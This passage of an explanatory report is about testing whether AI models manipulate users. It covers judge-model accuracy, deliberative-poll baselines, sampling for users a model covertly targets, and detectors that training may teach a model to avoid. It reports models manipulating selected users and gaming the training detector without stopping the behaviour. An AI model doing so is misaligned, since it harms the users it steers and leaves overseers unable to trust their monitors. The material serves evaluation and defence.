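The checks on the judge model are more directly relevant to a penalty. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. The researchers then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, using up to 100 for each cue. On this set, accuracy fell to 57.3% and precision was 69.9%, so human labellers did not see the cue in about three of every ten responses the judge flagged. In another small check, experts barely agreed with the judge or with the other labellers.

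The harder set contained no obvious negatives, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. They may be a better guide to what happens during training, because a penalty removes the clearest violations first and the remaining responses are more likely to be borderline, like those in the harder set. A company that checked its judge only on clear examples would be testing it on responses that training will soon make rare.

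When a language model played the participant, the judge found cues in 64.5% of responses with cue instructions and 22.3% with only the covert goal, more than double the rates with real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. When they asked the model only to help a simulated participant decide, the judge still found cues in 1.9% of responses. Some of these may have been real lapses, but if most were false alarms, this judge would fail the invented company's 1% limit.

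### Why persuasion alone is not proof

The outcome figures measure persuasion in general, not successful manipulation alone. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants could have responded to manipulative cues, to sound arguments or to both. They suggest, for example, that people in the finance studies may have been persuaded more than those who read cards partly because a conversation let them engage with the technical details, which would be legitimate influence.

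To tell whether a change in a user's views is suspect, a tester has to compare it with a change that people consider legitimate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes that comparison from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. The researchers used results from four American polls covering 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbots.

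Next, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it.

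The models therefore changed people's opinions, and on average the effect resembled that of hearing both sides. That is evidence against a strong general bias, but it doesn't show that every conversation was unbiased, because a flattering model and a well-informed one could produce the same average. People's views also became slightly more spread out after talking to the models, whereas in the polls they had become less spread out. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues think the models may have agreed with users more than a discussion group would, but they did not test this.

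A deliberative poll is attractive as a declared baseline because people who disagree about a tax may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to think about it. Somebody still has to defend the choices involved, since experts select the briefing material and the method comes from a Western liberal tradition that not every culture shares. Poll results also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

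Hewitt and colleagues advise against training a model to match the polls. A model could produce the same average shift by different means, and a penalty for departing from the polls would also apply to an answer that informed people better than the poll had. They recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the company that made the model.

The subscription company could run a smaller version of this procedure by giving a few hundred subscribers the full facts, letting them talk to one another and to a consumer adviser, and recording how many still wanted to cancel. This would be too slow for scoring individual responses, but it could show whether the balanced answer the company wrote as its baseline leads to similar decisions.

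### Finding the users who are targeted

A low average rate can hide severe manipulation of a few people, as it did with the therapy model that targeted 2% of its users. Suppose a model manipulates 2% of users in half of their conversations and nobody else. If everyone uses it equally often, 1% of all conversations are affected. A tester who reads 100 random conversations has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no manipulation, and would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

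If the detector recognizes only one in five manipulative conversations, the chance that it catches none in a random sample of 100 rises to about 82%. In 100 conversations with the targeted users, about 50 would be manipulative, and the same detector would flag about 10 of them.

The tester doesn't know which users the model targets, but even a rough guess helps a lot. Suppose the tester can pick out a tenth of all users that includes everyone the model targets. One in five users in that group is then a target, and one in ten of the group's conversations is affected. The chance that a random sample of 100 of those conversations includes no affected ones is about 0.003%.

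Data from real use give some idea of where to look. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, the consumer site of the AI company Anthropic. They looked for conversations that risked leading users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. This category is broader than manipulation, since many of the users had asked the assistant to decide for them or sought confirmation of what they already believed.

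The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no such case about 47% of the time. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and the risk rose with the user's vulnerability. A tester should therefore sample conversations on high-risk topics and with vulnerable users far more heavily than their share of traffic.

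Testers who look for obvious signs of vulnerability will not always find the users a model would manipulate. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the only sign of an exploitable user was a favourite colour, and nobody would think to sample by that. Testers can also send the model the same request many times, change one detail about the user each time, and look for details that change the advice without good reason. Williams and colleagues note that only the developer can inspect a model's behaviour on its training conversations, and other conversations may not contain the details that trigger manipulation. Independent auditors would need the developer to give them access to the training conversations.

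### Tests after training

After training, the company should score the model with detectors that were not used in training. Suppose that, before training, the training detector and a separate one each flagged 10% of replies in a set of difficult conversations. If the training detector now flags 1% and the separate one flags 8%, the model has probably learned to avoid the training detector more than it has learned to stop manipulating. A fall to 1% on both would be much stronger evidence that it has learned to stop manipulating.

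Agreement between two detectors is weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes. Two judge models with similar training and the same list of cues may both miss that the assistant left out a price. A second detector is more useful if it has different information, such as the full price list, the log of the assistant's tool calls or users' beliefs before and after the conversation. The company must also not keep retraining until the second detector gives a good result. If it trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score, it has in effect optimized against that detector too, so it should keep another one for the final check.

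A detector that reads the conversation cannot determine whether the user will later regret the outcome. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after each conversation, which they list as a limitation. Users' ratings at the time may even be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, that those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average.

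The same researchers found cases in which users sent personal messages the assistant had drafted and later returned to say things like "it wasn't me". They saw signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

The company should therefore contact a sample of users a month or so later. An interviewer could ask what the user now believes about the saved history, whether they are glad they stayed or left, and whether they have used the history since. The interviewer would then explain how the assistant had influenced them and what the company stood to gain, and ask whether they would have accepted that. The explanation should come after the first questions because it could change how users remember the decision.

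These interviews need a comparison group, since people regret plenty of decisions that nobody manipulated. The company could randomly give some users the balanced answer when they ask about cancelling, and interview them too. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so if 22% of the assistant's users regret their decision and 20% of the comparison group do, the difference could easily be chance. The people the assistant harmed most may also be the least willing to answer. Interviews are too slow and expensive to use as a reward, but they can show whether the detector flags the replies that users later reject.

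### What is possible now, and whose judgement it needs

For a narrow service like this one, a developer could meet some of the requirements today and others only in part.

| Requirement | Possible now? | Value judgement it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Yes | Which conversations matter enough to cover |
| Named beliefs and choices | Yes for facts and decisions, less so for feelings and values | Which changes in a person need protection |
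| Requested or accepted influence | Partly, through settings and interviews | Whose view counts when users change their minds |
| Declared baseline | Yes for narrow questions, seldom for political ones | What a fair answer contains |
| Evidence of why a response was selected | Only in occasional audits | What counts as a good reason |
| Few penalties for honest answers | Yes, for types that testers think to include | How much useful advice to lose in order to stop manipulation |
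| Detection gap that survives training | Only for manipulation that testers can recognize | How much undetected manipulation to tolerate |
| Acceptable results for vulnerable users | Partly, because nobody can list every group at risk | How much risk to a few is acceptable for a benefit to many |

Engineers can choose the sample sizes and calculate the error rates, but they should not be the only ones making the judgements in the last column. The subscription company earns more when people stay, so it has an interest in calling its own warning balanced. A consumer body without that interest would be a better judge of the reference answer. Users can best say what pressure they want, within limits that protect them when they are in no state to decide. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis know more than the company about which replies harm people in one. On contested political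 questions, a panel of citizens with opposing views would have a better claim than any developer to decide what counts as fair.

These people will sometimes disagree about a threshold because they want different things, and better measurement can't settle that. If a stricter penalty would stop 10 manipulative replies a day but also suppress 50 honest warnings about lost data, a consumer body might accept this tradeoff, while users who lost their files would not. The company should record who chose the threshold and why before it sees the results, so that it can't move the threshold to suit the model it has already trained.
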